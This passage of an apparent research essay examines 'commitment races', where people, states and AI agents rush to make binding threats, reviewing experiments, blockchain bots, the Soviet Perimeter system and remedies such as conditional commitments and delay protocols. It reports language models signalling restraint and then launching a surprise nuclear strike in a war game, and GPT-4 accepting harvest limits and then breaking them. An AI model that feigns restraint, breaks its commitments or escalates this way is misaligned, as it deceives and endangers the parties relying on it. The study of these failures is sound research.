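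Making commitments easier to revoke would help only if a party could gain by retreating. A party that loses 0.1 by backing out will not do so if its rival demands 0.95, as in the earlier example. A human override on an automated commitment could fail for the same reason, even if the people in charge had plenty of time. Commitments that expire on their own do not depend on anyone choosing to retreat, but the parties still suffer any losses from the delay.

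### Measurements that would settle the dispute

Researchers would need records of all attempts to commit, including those that ended in a deal, to find out how often commitments collide. A list of strikes and wars leaves out the cases in which one side gave way, and it includes conflicts with other causes. For example, a union may strike because it does not know how much the employer can afford, even if neither side has bound itself to anything.

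Four measurements would be especially useful:

- How often attempts succeed, and whether rival attempts tend to succeed together.
- How long a party takes to verify its rival's commitment, compared with the time between the two commitments.
- What an attempt costs as a share of what is at stake, and whether modest claims cost less than aggressive ones.
- How much the parties lose in a collision, and how often one of them backs down before they lose everything.

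An experiment could also distinguish between the models. Researchers could tell both parties the size of the pie, charge a small fee for each attempt at commitment, and raise the chance of success from 60% to 90%. Conflict should rise from 36% to 81% if the parties behave as in the 2008 model, but stay near zero if they settle on fair demands.

The researchers could then let the slower party see the faster one's commitment before choosing. In theory, this should eliminate conflict and raise the faster party's share. But Schelling acknowledged that a seller might, out of spite, refuse an offer he would gain by accepting. If people or AI systems often do the same, visible commitments will still lead to conflict.

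## Whether people, states and AI agents rush to commit

Experimenters can test for a race by letting two rivals choose when to commit and watching whether they hurry. Most experiments on threats and promises fix the time of commitment in advance, so they can show whether commitments work but not whether people rush to make them. The main exceptions come from research on markets.

### Firms that could choose their moment

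Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, had 70 students in Berlin act as firms choosing how much to produce. In theory, if two firms choose at the same time, each makes 8 units and earns 64. If one visibly commits to 12 units while the other waits, the other earns the most by making 6. The first firm then earns 72 and the second 36. If both commit to 12, neither earns anything.

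A firm could fix its output early or wait to see what its rival had done, as in Hamilton and Slutsky's timing game. The students faced a random rival each round, so they had little chance to build a reputation.

Forty of the participants played ten rounds of a simple version of the game in which the only outputs were 6, 8 and 12. They committed early in just 34% of their decisions. Early commitments to 12, the aggressive choice, made up 9.5% of all decisions, compared with 18% in the equilibrium where both firms behave alike and sometimes commit to 12.

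Huck and colleagues' table of outcomes allows a rough comparison of threats with restraint, though they did not set out to make one. Committing to 12 corresponds to a threat and committing to 6 to restraint, because 6 leaves the rival more room than if both had made 8. The table below covers the rounds in which one firm committed early and the other waited.

| Early commitment | Cases | First firm's average earnings | Second firm's average earnings | First-mover advantage |
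|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (aggressive) | 27 | 51.6 | 29.9 | 21.6 |
| 8 (neutral) | 45 | 64.4 | 63.4 | 1.0 |
| 6 (restrained) | 22 | 60.0 | 78.9 | −18.9 |

The first-mover advantage is positive for aggression and negative for restraint, as the claimed asymmetry predicts. But the aggressive firms earned less than the restrained ones, and less than the 64 they would have earned if both firms had made 8. In 17 of the 27 cases, the second firm punished the aggressive firm by making 8 or 12 units, although it would have earned more by making 6. The aggressive firms' advantage is large only because their rivals earned even less. Whether a firm should hurry also depends on what it would earn if nobody hurried, and in this version firms that waited earned 62.6 on average. With so few cases, the exact averages don't mean much.

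The other 30 students played a longer version of about 30 rounds, in which they could choose any whole number of units from 3 to 15. They committed early in 61% of their decisions, which looks more like a rush. But only about one in ten of these early commitments was to 12 units. Commitments to 8 or 10 were much more common, and the share to 6 or 7 rose from 10% in the first half to 24% in the second.

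The students had good reason to avoid committing early to 12 units, which earned 33 on average, compared with 59 for an early commitment to 8 and 54 for waiting. By the second half of the experiment, the typical reply to 12 was about 10 units instead of 6. At those outputs, the first firm earns 24 instead of the 72 it expected, and the second earns 20 instead of the 36 it could have earned by producing 6.

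It isn't clear why so many students committed early to making 8 units. Some may have wanted to make leading less attractive to a rival, who would earn only 48 by making 12 units against their 8. DARPA moved early for a similar reason in McAdams's example.

Huck and colleagues think that people dislike ending up with much less than their rival and will give up profit to prevent it. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) explain the same data with a model in which people think only a few steps ahead. For realistic numbers of steps, the model rules out the outcome in which one firm leads with 12 and the other gives way, but it allows early commitments between 8 and 12. If resentment holds people back from racing, AI systems might race unless they also punish greedy rivals. If people fail to race because they don't think far enough ahead, AI systems that reason better might race more.

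In a related experiment, firms announced when they would produce before choosing how much. Theory predicted that both would choose the first period. *Endogenous timing in duopoly* (Fonseca, Müller and Normann, 2006) reports that the way people behaved once the timing was settled made the choice of period closer to a coordination game, in which each firm does best by picking the same period as the other. This creates much less pressure to move early than a race does, because two firms that expect each other to wait can both wait.

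### Threats and promises at a fixed moment

The experiment by Chlass and Miettinen is closer to Schelling's bargaining by letter. In it, 288 participants in Jena played 16 rounds, each with a different partner. In each pair, a proposer suggested how to divide 12 euros and a responder accepted or refused. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In some sessions, both players could first bind themselves to a minimum share without seeing the other's choice.

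Almost everyone in both roles ended up committing to 5 or 6 euros, although in theory only the responder should commit, and should demand 10. By the last rounds their commitments hardly ever conflicted, and agreement was about 26 percentage points more likely than when nobody could commit.

This result shows that people who can bind themselves irrevocably, and who fear that a rival is doing the same, may settle on a fair share instead of demanding as much as they can. The responders were bolder when only they could commit. The result doesn't test the prediction that conflict occurs with probability q², because every commitment was certain to succeed. Participants also couldn't choose when to commit.

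Chlass and Miettinen describe another experiment, by Chen and colleagues (2024), in which some responders learned of the proposer's commitment before making their own. Responders committed in much the same way with or without this information, which suggests that they were not very worried about a collision.

Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025), in *Credible Threats*, studied non-binding messages. Their 294 participants at Virginia Tech played a game in which one player could share money or grab most of it. If that player grabbed, the other could accept the smaller amount or punish by leaving both with nothing. In half the sessions, the potential victim could send a message first.

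Just over half of these messages contained a threat. The first player shared 58% of the time when messages were possible and 41% when they were not. In the basic version of the game, players who grabbed despite a threat were punished 43% of the time, compared with 18% after other messages. So most of the threats that failed were not carried out, but threats still encouraged sharing.

The experiment also weakly suggests that victims lost little by having to wait before sending their message. In the basic version, the victim sent the message before the first player acted. In another version, the victim could send it only after the first player had started to grab and had one more chance to share. Messages raised the rate of sharing by about 19 percentage points in the basic version and 16 in the other.

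This comparison is imperfect because players who knew that a message might come later may have shared at once to avoid it, and because the figures include messages that were not threats. More importantly, only the victim could send messages, so there was no rival to race to make a threat first.

Ellingsen and Johannesson's *Promises, Threats and Fairness* (2004) comes closest to comparing threats with restraint. In their experiment, 103 pairs of students in Stockholm played a single round. A seller could spend 60 kronor to create 100, and the buyer then proposed how to divide the 100. If the seller refused, neither got any of the 100, and the seller still lost the 60. The buyer could therefore exploit a seller who had already paid.

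| Who could send a message | Pairs | Sellers who invested | Average profit of those who invested (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40 | 35% | −12.9 |
| Seller | 33 | 64% | −6.4 |
| Buyer | 30 | 53% | 8.8 |

Nine sellers explicitly threatened to refuse any offer below a certain amount. Five of their buyers offered less anyway, and only one of the five sellers carried out the threat. Of the buyers who explicitly promised a fair share, ten had partners who invested, and all ten kept their promise.

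Ellingsen and Johannesson attribute the difference to people's dislike of unequal outcomes. A buyer who shares fairly makes the outcome more equal, whereas a seller who refuses a poor offer is left 60 kronor down. They note that the result might change if the stronger party made the threats and the weaker one made the promises, as with a kidnapper and a hostage. The numbers are also very small, and the messages came at a fixed moment. Still, the promises look more useful than a theory based only on the reward for going first might suggest, because the buyers who made them got sellers to invest without having to race anyone to commit.

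### Language models that threaten and promise

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played one of these games against a copy of itself. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

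The models could therefore threaten or promise restraint, but they couldn't bind themselves to either. They also chose at the same time on every turn, so neither could commit first and let the other respond. Payne's experiment can show how models use threats, but not whether they would race to make binding ones.

The threats did not work very well. Payne counts 268 nuclear-level actions for which the opponent's next move was recorded. These include alerts and posturing as well as attacks. The opponent de-escalated after 25% of them. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices.

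Restraint did badly too, at least when it was unconditional. In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 usually signalled restraint and then acted on it. Its opponents learned to expect this and exploited it, and GPT-5.2 lost all four games. A party that cooperates whatever its rival does would be exploited in the same way in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline. In one of them it held back for most of the game, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19, just before the deadline on turn 20. A random accident built into the game turned this into all-out war. Gemini had expected a conventional attack because of GPT-5.2's earlier restraint. A party that plans to attack later can therefore benefit from an early reputation for restraint, so its rivals have good reason to want something more binding than a record of good behaviour.

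Half of the 12 games with a deadline ended more than two turns before it, and the other half ended at or near it, so the deadlines did not simply make the models act sooner. Payne also notes that the deadlines came with different scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

In every game about a rising and a declining power, the models argued for acting before the balance shifted, which suggests a fear of waiting. But the concern was losing strength or an opportunity, not a rival committing itself first.

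Payne suggests that believable threats may speed up a conflict. Two copies of Claude found each other highly credible, and their game reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended by turn 7. However, two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, and their game lasted 40 turns. There was only one such game for each model, so it is hard to conclude much.

Researchers have also let language models make binding commitments. In *FRP-38*, an undated project summary from Flashbots, an organisation that studies trading on blockchains, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 played cooperation games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models could agree to contracts from a fixed set. The contracts greatly increased cooperation in the simpler games but had mixed results in more complicated ones.

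In one game the players harvested apples, which grow back more slowly if too many are picked. Several times GPT-4 proposed or accepted a contract that limited its harvest while it was surrounded by apples, then picked them anyway and incurred the penalty. GPT-3 and Claude refused contracts more often. GPT-4 made commitments it would have done better without, and there is no sign that a rival was hurrying it. The summary describes neither threats nor a choice of when to commit, and all three models are now old.

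### Bots that pay to go first

Software already competes to be first when real money is at stake. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. Some blockchains also run "smart contracts", programs that carry out an agreement automatically. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, argue that AI researchers should learn from how people and bots exploit these systems.

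A transaction becomes binding when a block producer adds it to the record. The producer also decides the order of the transactions in each block, and this order can be worth a lot. Suppose a token is cheaper on one automated exchange than on another, and the first bot to trade on the difference will make $1,000:

1. One bot sends in the trade and offers the block producer $50 to put it first.
2. A second bot sees the waiting trade, copies it and offers $60.
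3. The first bot raises its offer to $70, and the bidding continues.
4. If neither bot gives up early, the winner may end up paying nearly $1,000 for a trade that makes $1,000.

On the Ethereum blockchain, bots have bid up the transaction fee, called gas, to have their transactions processed first. People called these contests "priority gas auctions". The bots are competing for a first-mover advantage, but most of the gain can go to whoever sells the first place.

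This race differs slightly from the one Kokotajlo describes, in which agents avoid learning what a rival has done. The second bot waits to see its rival's trade and then pays to get ahead of it, which it can do only because the first bot's trade is not yet binding. Speed matters less here than knowing what others are about to do and having some influence over the order of trades.

The blockchain also prevents the kind of collision that Schelling feared, in which two sides commit before either learns of the other's commitment. Transactions in the same block always have an order, so if the first one takes the profit, the second usually fails and its sender still pays a fee. Rival states have nobody to put their threats in order.

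People built these bots to compete for profit, not to threaten harm. The bots' behavior shows that programs will compete to be first when it is profitable, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI system would decide on its own to commit early.

Sun and colleagues expect AI agents that make contracts to compete to move first. They cite earlier experiments in which one agent learned to propose contracts that gave it almost all the gains from cooperation. An agent might also win the race by flooding the communication network so that its rivals' commitments never arrive, though this is a prediction.

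### A commitment that nobody announced

The Soviet Perimeter system, which went into service in 1985, is the most famous attempt to automate nuclear retaliation. Some details remain uncertain because Russia has released few documents and outsiders rely largely on accounts from former Soviet officers and designers.

By most accounts, the system was only partly automatic. Soviet leaders first had to activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could launch rockets that would fly across the country and broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners also considered a version with no crew but don't seem to have put one into service.

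The Soviet Union never told the United States about Perimeter, which became widely known in the West only in 1993, through the American analyst Bruce Blair. As with the doomsday device in *Dr. Strangelove*, this secrecy is odd if Perimeter was meant to deter an attack.

One explanation is that Perimeter was partly meant to calm the Soviet leaders themselves, according to Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had worked on nuclear command systems. A leader who knew that retaliation was assured did not have to fire at the first warning, which might be false. Secrecy may also have made the system harder to attack, and the Soviet military kept most things secret anyway.

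The United States had some of the same parts. From the 1960s until 1991 it kept rockets that could broadcast launch orders, and it had flying command posts that could take over if an attack destroyed those on the ground. But people still had to give the order, and there is no public evidence that the United States ever built an automatic trigger.

Perimeter is therefore a poor example of a commitment race. A state in such a race wants its rival to see its commitment as early as possible, but the Soviet Union hid this one. The Soviet threat to retaliate was also compatible with the American one, so the Soviet Union had little to gain by committing first. If Yarynich was right, the system was meant to let people wait longer before making an irreversible decision. The Soviet Union may have built it because it feared a surprise attack on its leaders with American weapons, which is different from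 fearing American commitments.

We can't tell from one secret system how states usually behave. A government might well rush to announce an automatic threat if it wanted to seize territory or force a concession. Payne mentions survey research by Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because they leave people less control.

### Comparing threats with restraint

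None of these studies compares when people make threats with when they commit to restraint. Huck and colleagues let people choose when to act and how aggressively, but in a market with no explicit threats or promises. Ellingsen and Johannesson compared threats with promises, but they fixed the timing.

An experiment could combine the two. Each pair of players would have a minute in which to commit, and both would see at once if either did. To give them a reason to wait, any commitment in the first 30 seconds would have a 20% chance of cancelling the round and leaving both with nothing. Different pairs would play one of three games:

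- In Chicken, a player can commit to insisting. With the payoffs used earlier, the first to commit gets 4 and the other gets 2.
- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can commit to cooperating if the other does. Both then get 3, whoever commits.
- In the earlier game about cutting 10 units of emissions, a player can commit to cutting 3 units and no more. If each starts with 9 points, this leaves it with 6 and the other with 2.

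The table shows what a player can expect on average. "Wait" means committing as soon as the first 30 seconds are over. If both players choose the same time, each is equally likely to commit first.

| Game | Both wait | Rush while rival waits | Wait while rival rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 3 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Emissions | 4 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

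In Chicken and the emissions game, a player does better by rushing to commit whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both rush. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, nobody gains by rushing. If people rush in Chicken but not in the emissions game, the kind of commitment matters more than the stakes. If they rush in both, the stakes matter more. If they rush in neither, as the behavior of Huck's students might suggest, the incentive to race may be too weak to overcome people's caution or their fear of angering a rival.

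Some people would commit early out of impatience or confusion. To measure this, the experimenters should also run each game with only one player able to commit. That player has no rival who could commit first, and always does better by waiting. If there is a race, players would commit earlier when both can commit than when only one can.

Each player should also choose in advance when to commit if the other has not yet done so. Otherwise the first commitment would end the contest, and the experimenters would not learn how long the other player had meant to wait. They would need about 200 pairs in each version of each game, or roughly 2,400 people in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-percentage-point difference between two games in this extra haste.

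AI systems could play the same games, but experimenters would learn less about them from a clock. A better test would let each system decide how much to reason before it commits, and would hide a mistake in the commitment that only longer reasoning would reveal. If Kokotajlo is right about the effect of a race, the systems should miss the mistake more often when a rival can also commit.

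## Whether conditional commitments can end the race

A party in a Prisoner's Dilemma can secure cooperation by promising to match what its rival does. If both parties make this promise, however, their promises don't determine whether they cooperate, because they would keep them by both cooperating or by both defecting. If one promises to match its rival and the other promises to do the opposite of what its rival does, they can't both keep their promises.

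### Commitments that depend on commitments

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) avoids this problem by making each commitment depend on the other party's commitment instead of its action. In the paper's example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough or a flexible lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer therefore commits a spouse to cooperate only if the other spouse has made the same conditional commitment.

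Each of them can also do without a lawyer. The table shows what one of them earns, using the same Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs as before.

| | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other cooperates, no lawyer | Other is aggressive, no lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire flexible lawyer | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Hire tough lawyer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Cooperate, no lawyer | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
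| Be aggressive, no lawyer | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other person does. Neither person gains by hiring first or has a reason to avoid finding out what the other has done.

This does not carry over to every game. Kalai and colleagues prove that with a rich enough set of commitments, two parties can make almost any outcome stable, meaning that neither gains by changing its own commitment. Each party need only get at least as much as it could secure against a rival bent on hurting it, and many very unequal outcomes meet this requirement.

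In another game, two parties each get 2 if they fight and 0 if both give way. If only one gives way, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. Tossing a coin for the 10 is worth 5 to each. But a lottery that one party wins 80% of the time is also stable, because the other party's 20% chance is worth 2, the same as it would get by fighting.

Conditional commitments can still produce a race to commit first. Suppose one party first commits to a lottery that it wins 79% of the time, and to fighting if its rival does not commit to the same lottery. The rival gets 2.1 by accepting and 2 by fighting, so it accepts. The first party gets 7.9, and would have got 2.1 if its rival had made the mirror-image commitment first, so the first-mover advantage is 5.8. If both commit to lotteries that favour themselves before seeing the other's choice, they fight and get 2 each.

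Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to a real estate office with many possible contracts, where a sale goes through only if buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the two will probably agree on a contract if they can talk first. Talking helps most when both care more about signing something than about which contract they sign. But with 5.8 at stake, either might prefer to stop talking and commit.

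Xiong (2018) claims in a preliminary paper, *Commitment Design*, that a suitable procedure for making commitments can always produce an efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can gain unless someone else loses. Even if this is right, it would not end the contest, because the lottery that favours one party 79 to 21 is just as efficient as the coin toss.

### Agents that learned to commit

The lawyers in the divorce example follow fixed rules. Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, instead trained AI agents to find their own agreements. Each round of their games has three stages:

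1. Each agent proposes what it will do.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the combined plan.
3. If they all commit, the software running the game carries out the plan. If any agent refuses, each one acts as it likes.

Each agent learned to account for how its proposals affected the others' willingness to commit. In some versions, training also penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than with no agreement.

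In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. Agents trained without a way to commit ended up defecting, as did agents that could only offer each other payments. In a harder game, both agents got nothing unless exactly one made a sacrifice, in which case that agent lost 1 and the other gained 2. No agreement about a single round could benefit both. When the agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, and each gained an average of 0.5 per round.

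Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of up to ten agents that could contribute to a common fund. With the training penalty, the agents accepted more than 99% of the combined plans, and most contributed.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents refused to cooperate with a partner that proposed to defect, but they did not learn to be fair, since they accepted plans in which they alone would defect.

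Nobody can gain by committing first under these rules, because no commitment binds until everyone accepts it. The rules also prevent an agent from binding itself to punish a refusal. So the experiment shows that agents can learn to make useful conditional commitments when they cannot make threats. An agent that could also commit outside the procedure might still want to do so before the others make their proposals.

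### Making a collision less costly

Parties can fail to agree even if each can read the other's commitment perfectly. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their employers, A and B. Of the three possible times, the first is worth 3 to A and 1 to B, the second 1 to A and 3 to B, and the third 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, neither employer gets anything.

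Each assistant submits a program that can read the other's program and respond to it. Suppose each thinks the other's program will probably give way to a program that always insists on its favourite time. Both therefore submit programs that always insist, and the meeting never happens. Each made the best choice given its beliefs, but both were too optimistic that the other would give way.

DiGiovanni and colleagues look for ways to limit the damage, such as safe Pareto improvements. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how the parties act that leaves nobody worse off, whatever they would otherwise have done, and makes someone better off in at least some cases. For instance, two states that would otherwise go to war over a territory might agree to hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as the war would.

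Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each state, State A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would reduce each state's payoff by 20. The expected payoff from war is then 40 for A and 20 for B. A lottery for the territory with the same odds is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, so each state gains 20 by accepting the lottery instead of fighting.

The lottery could weaken A's bargaining position, though. If A demands 70 and the alternative is war, B accepts the remaining 30, because war is worth only 20 to B. If the alternative is the lottery, B refuses, and A gets 60 on average instead of 70. A would therefore agree to replace war with the lottery only if B also committed to accepting any offer it would have accepted to avoid a war. The lottery would then replace only the wars that the two states would otherwise have fought.

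The two assistants could do something similar by adding a clause to their programs that says, "If we would otherwise clash, choose the third time." Each employer then gets 1 instead of nothing. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that each party expects to do at least as well with a program that is willing to renegotiate, under these conditions:

- The parties submit their programs at the same time.
- Each program can read the other exactly and can tell whether it is willing to renegotiate.
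- Both parties know what each outcome is worth to the other.
- Neither expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

The parties might still disagree about which improvement to choose. In a more elaborate version, each program lists the outcomes it would accept, and the list can depend on the other program. If the lists overlap, the programs choose an efficient outcome from the overlap. Under similar conditions, each party gets at least as much as it would from the efficient outcome it likes least. In the meeting example, this minimum is 1, which is also what a party gets by giving way completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the parties may have no reason to agree on anything better than the minimum.

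The clause makes the benefit of committing first less certain. Suppose A visibly insists on the first time before B has chosen. Without the clause, B gets 1 by agreeing and nothing by holding out, so it agrees and A gets 3. With the clause, B gets 1 whether it agrees or holds out, so it has no reason to prefer agreeing, and if it holds out, A gets only 1.

But the clause also makes it safer for both of them to insist. If they would otherwise have tossed a coin to choose between the first two times, each would have got 2 on average, but if both now insist because they have less to fear from a clash, each gets only 1. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger in a research agenda from April 2026. It expects parties to agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if agreeing does not encourage the other side to demand more, and it has not settled how they would check this.

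The agenda also warns that a party that moves second may lose the chance of an improvement. The 2024 proofs assume that both parties choose at the same time, and it may be harder to give them a reason to agree if one has already committed.

Timing may matter even more for a type of improvement called a surrogate goal. For example, a hospital could bind itself to respond to a threat against a decoy file exactly as it would to a threat against its patient records. If deleting the decoy were easier for a blackmailer than deleting the records, the blackmailer would have reason to threaten the decoy instead, and a failed threat would do much less harm.

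The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks surrogate goals may work only if a party adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If a hospital decided how tough to be before it cared about the decoy, knowing that future threats would target only the decoy, it would have little to lose by being very tough. If it already cared about the decoy when it decided, it would have as much reason to be careful as it would without one.

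Both sides lose if they miss the chance to make conflict less destructive, so their situation looks more like a shared deadline than a race. That deadline also complicates any attempt to slow down commitments in general because, according to the agenda, AI systems that put off all their commitments might also put off the ones that could make conflict less destructive.

### A delay before commitments bind

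A protocol called Boomerang tackles the timing directly by making every commitment wait. Parties publish their commitments through a shared registry, which could be a blockchain or a powerful international body. The registry works as follows:

1. It records when each party published its commitment, which becomes binding only after a fixed delay.
2. Before the delay ends, the party submits a sealed decision to keep the commitment or withdraw it.
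3. A party's decision can depend on what happens to an earlier commitment, but normally not on what happens to a later one.

Suppose two drivers, Alice and Bob, are playing Chicken. If both insist on going straight, they crash and each loses 100. If only one insists, that driver gains 10 and the other loses 20. Alice commits to insisting, and a second later Bob does the same before seeing her commitment. Without a delay, they would crash.

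A one-minute delay gives Bob time to find out that Alice was first. He submits the decision "Withdraw my commitment if Alice keeps hers." Alice keeps hers, so Bob yields. His conditional decision can't do worse than insisting regardless, because he still gains 10 if Alice withdraws and yields, and he loses 20 instead of 100 if she doesn't.

An extra rule lets an earlier commitment depend on a later one if both parties allow it. Bob might offer to stop his car, admit that Alice is braver and pay her 1, as long as she stops too. Alice would then gain 11 and Bob would lose only 1, so a hasty commitment need not determine the final outcome.

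The protocol still rewards being first. Alice gains 10, but she would have lost 20 if Bob had committed before her, so the first-mover advantage is 30. But the protocol does make rushing less harmful. In the earlier example of two AI systems that could either commit at once or think for a month, each lost 0.25 on average by rushing because of the risk of a mistake. If they had a month to find and withdraw mistaken commitments, they would still rush but would lose nothing on average.

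A new race could start just before the deadline. If Bob can prove to Alice in time that he will insist whatever she does, she does better by withdrawing and losing 20 than by crashing and losing 100. To prevent this, the protocol lets anyone who learns a sealed decision early cancel the commitment. But Bob could announce his decision publicly and pay a trusted agent to seal it, so that Alice believes him without getting the information she needs to cancel the commitment. If Alice can do this too, each will try to convince the other first, and they will crash if neither hears from the other in time.

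Bob might also hurry to submit his sealed decision, because acting quickly suggests that he doesn't plan to withdraw. The registry could prevent this by refusing decisions during the first part of the delay. Alice might also keep rejecting Bob's offers in the hope of a better one until it is too late to make a deal, so the registry would need an earlier deadline for offers.

It would be harder to stop parties from making commitments outside the registry. A party that could bind itself immediately that way would have a strong reason to do so while its rival waited.

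### Would advanced AI systems solve the problem themselves?

Some people expect capable AI systems to find a way out of the race without help. One idea is that a system could sometimes refuse unfair demands, even from a rival that can't back down. If it thinks an even split is fair, it could accept a demand for 80 out of 100 only 60% of the time. The rival would then get 48 on average, less than the 50 it would have got by asking for an even split.

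This could also limit the damage when two systems disagree about what is fair. In the earlier example, A thought it deserved 6.67 units out of 10 and B thought an even split was fair. B could accept A's demand 74% of the time, so A would average slightly less than 5. About a quarter of the time they would fail to agree, but they would not go to war.

The April 2025 proposal for escaping a rival's influence uses gradual punishment instead. Each system claims a share before looking at the other's claim, then destroys whatever the other takes beyond what its own claim leaves. It also destroys another half point of the other's share for every point by which its own final share falls short of its claim. If both claim 51%, each ends up with 47%. But if both claim 60%, each ends up with only 20%, and if both claim two thirds, nothing is left. The method therefore works well only if the claims add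 up to little more than 100%.

Both ideas rely on rivals expecting resistance. The April 2025 proposal's author noticed that a system might do better to make an exception for a rival that had committed without considering how the system would respond. Resisting such a rival leaves the system worse off and seems to discourage nobody. But if systems make this exception, a party can win by committing before it has thought about the other side. That would again reward the haste described in *The Commitment Races problem*.

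There are other reasons to doubt that AI systems would solve the problem. A system could be very good at working alone, or at helping a group with a shared aim, without being good at dealing with rival commitments. Training may also give it few examples to learn from. The two assistants that failed to arrange a meeting made sensible choices based on beliefs that turned out to be wrong.

Having AI systems agree on rules before they know how powerful each will be might not end the race either. A system that is equally likely to become strong or weak might still prefer rules that permit threats. If it would gain 10 from such rules when strong and lose 4 when weak, its expected gain would be 3.

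People might also make mistakes before an AI system can think. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but it isn't confident enough to rely on this. For example, developers might, as a precaution, forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the system could not adopt a surrogate goal.

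The Center's researchers have found that current AI models mostly reason poorly about these improvements, even when given plenty of background information. This evidence is informal, and future models may do much better. They would still need to understand the problem before they or their developers made irreversible commitments.

### Remedies for states

States rarely let rivals inspect their military software, so they can't rely on commitment programs that read each other's code. Conditional laws and compulsory delays look more useful to them than the other remedies above.

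Countries can at least read each other's laws. DiGiovanni and colleagues mention that a climate bill could bind a country only if other countries' bills contain certain terms. Such bills would work much like flexible lawyers, provided that each country can observe the others' emissions and expects them not to repeal their laws. They would protect a country from being the only one to cut its emissions, but they would not stop another country from passing its bill first and offering only a small cut.

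Conditions might also help states share secrets. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* describes cases in which parties can cooperate fully if they reveal private information conditionally, but not if they must reveal it unconditionally. States could exchange inspection data this way, but they would still have to check that the data were genuine.

The lottery is much harder to use because the loser has a reason to fight anyway, unless someone can force it to accept the result. A state that loses the lottery gets nothing, whereas going to war would still be worth 20 to State B and 40 to State A. States would find it easier to agree to spare certain targets in a war, because each could see whether the other was keeping the agreement and retaliate if it wasn't.

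A delay requires much less trust in software. States could agree, for example, to announce any automated threat 90 days before switching it on, which would give them time to find conflicts with other commitments. A state might secretly switch its system on early, as the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. But a hidden threat can't win concessions, so the state would have to reveal that it had broken the agreement to profit from being first.

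The delay suits deterrent threats less well, because a state that fears an imminent attack may not be able to wait 90 days. An exception for deterrence would be easy to abuse, since a state could describe almost any threat as defensive. If a state breaks the rule, its target may still do better to give way once the threat is in force, even if the violation is detected. Other states would therefore have to impose a penalty greater than what the state could gain from the threat.
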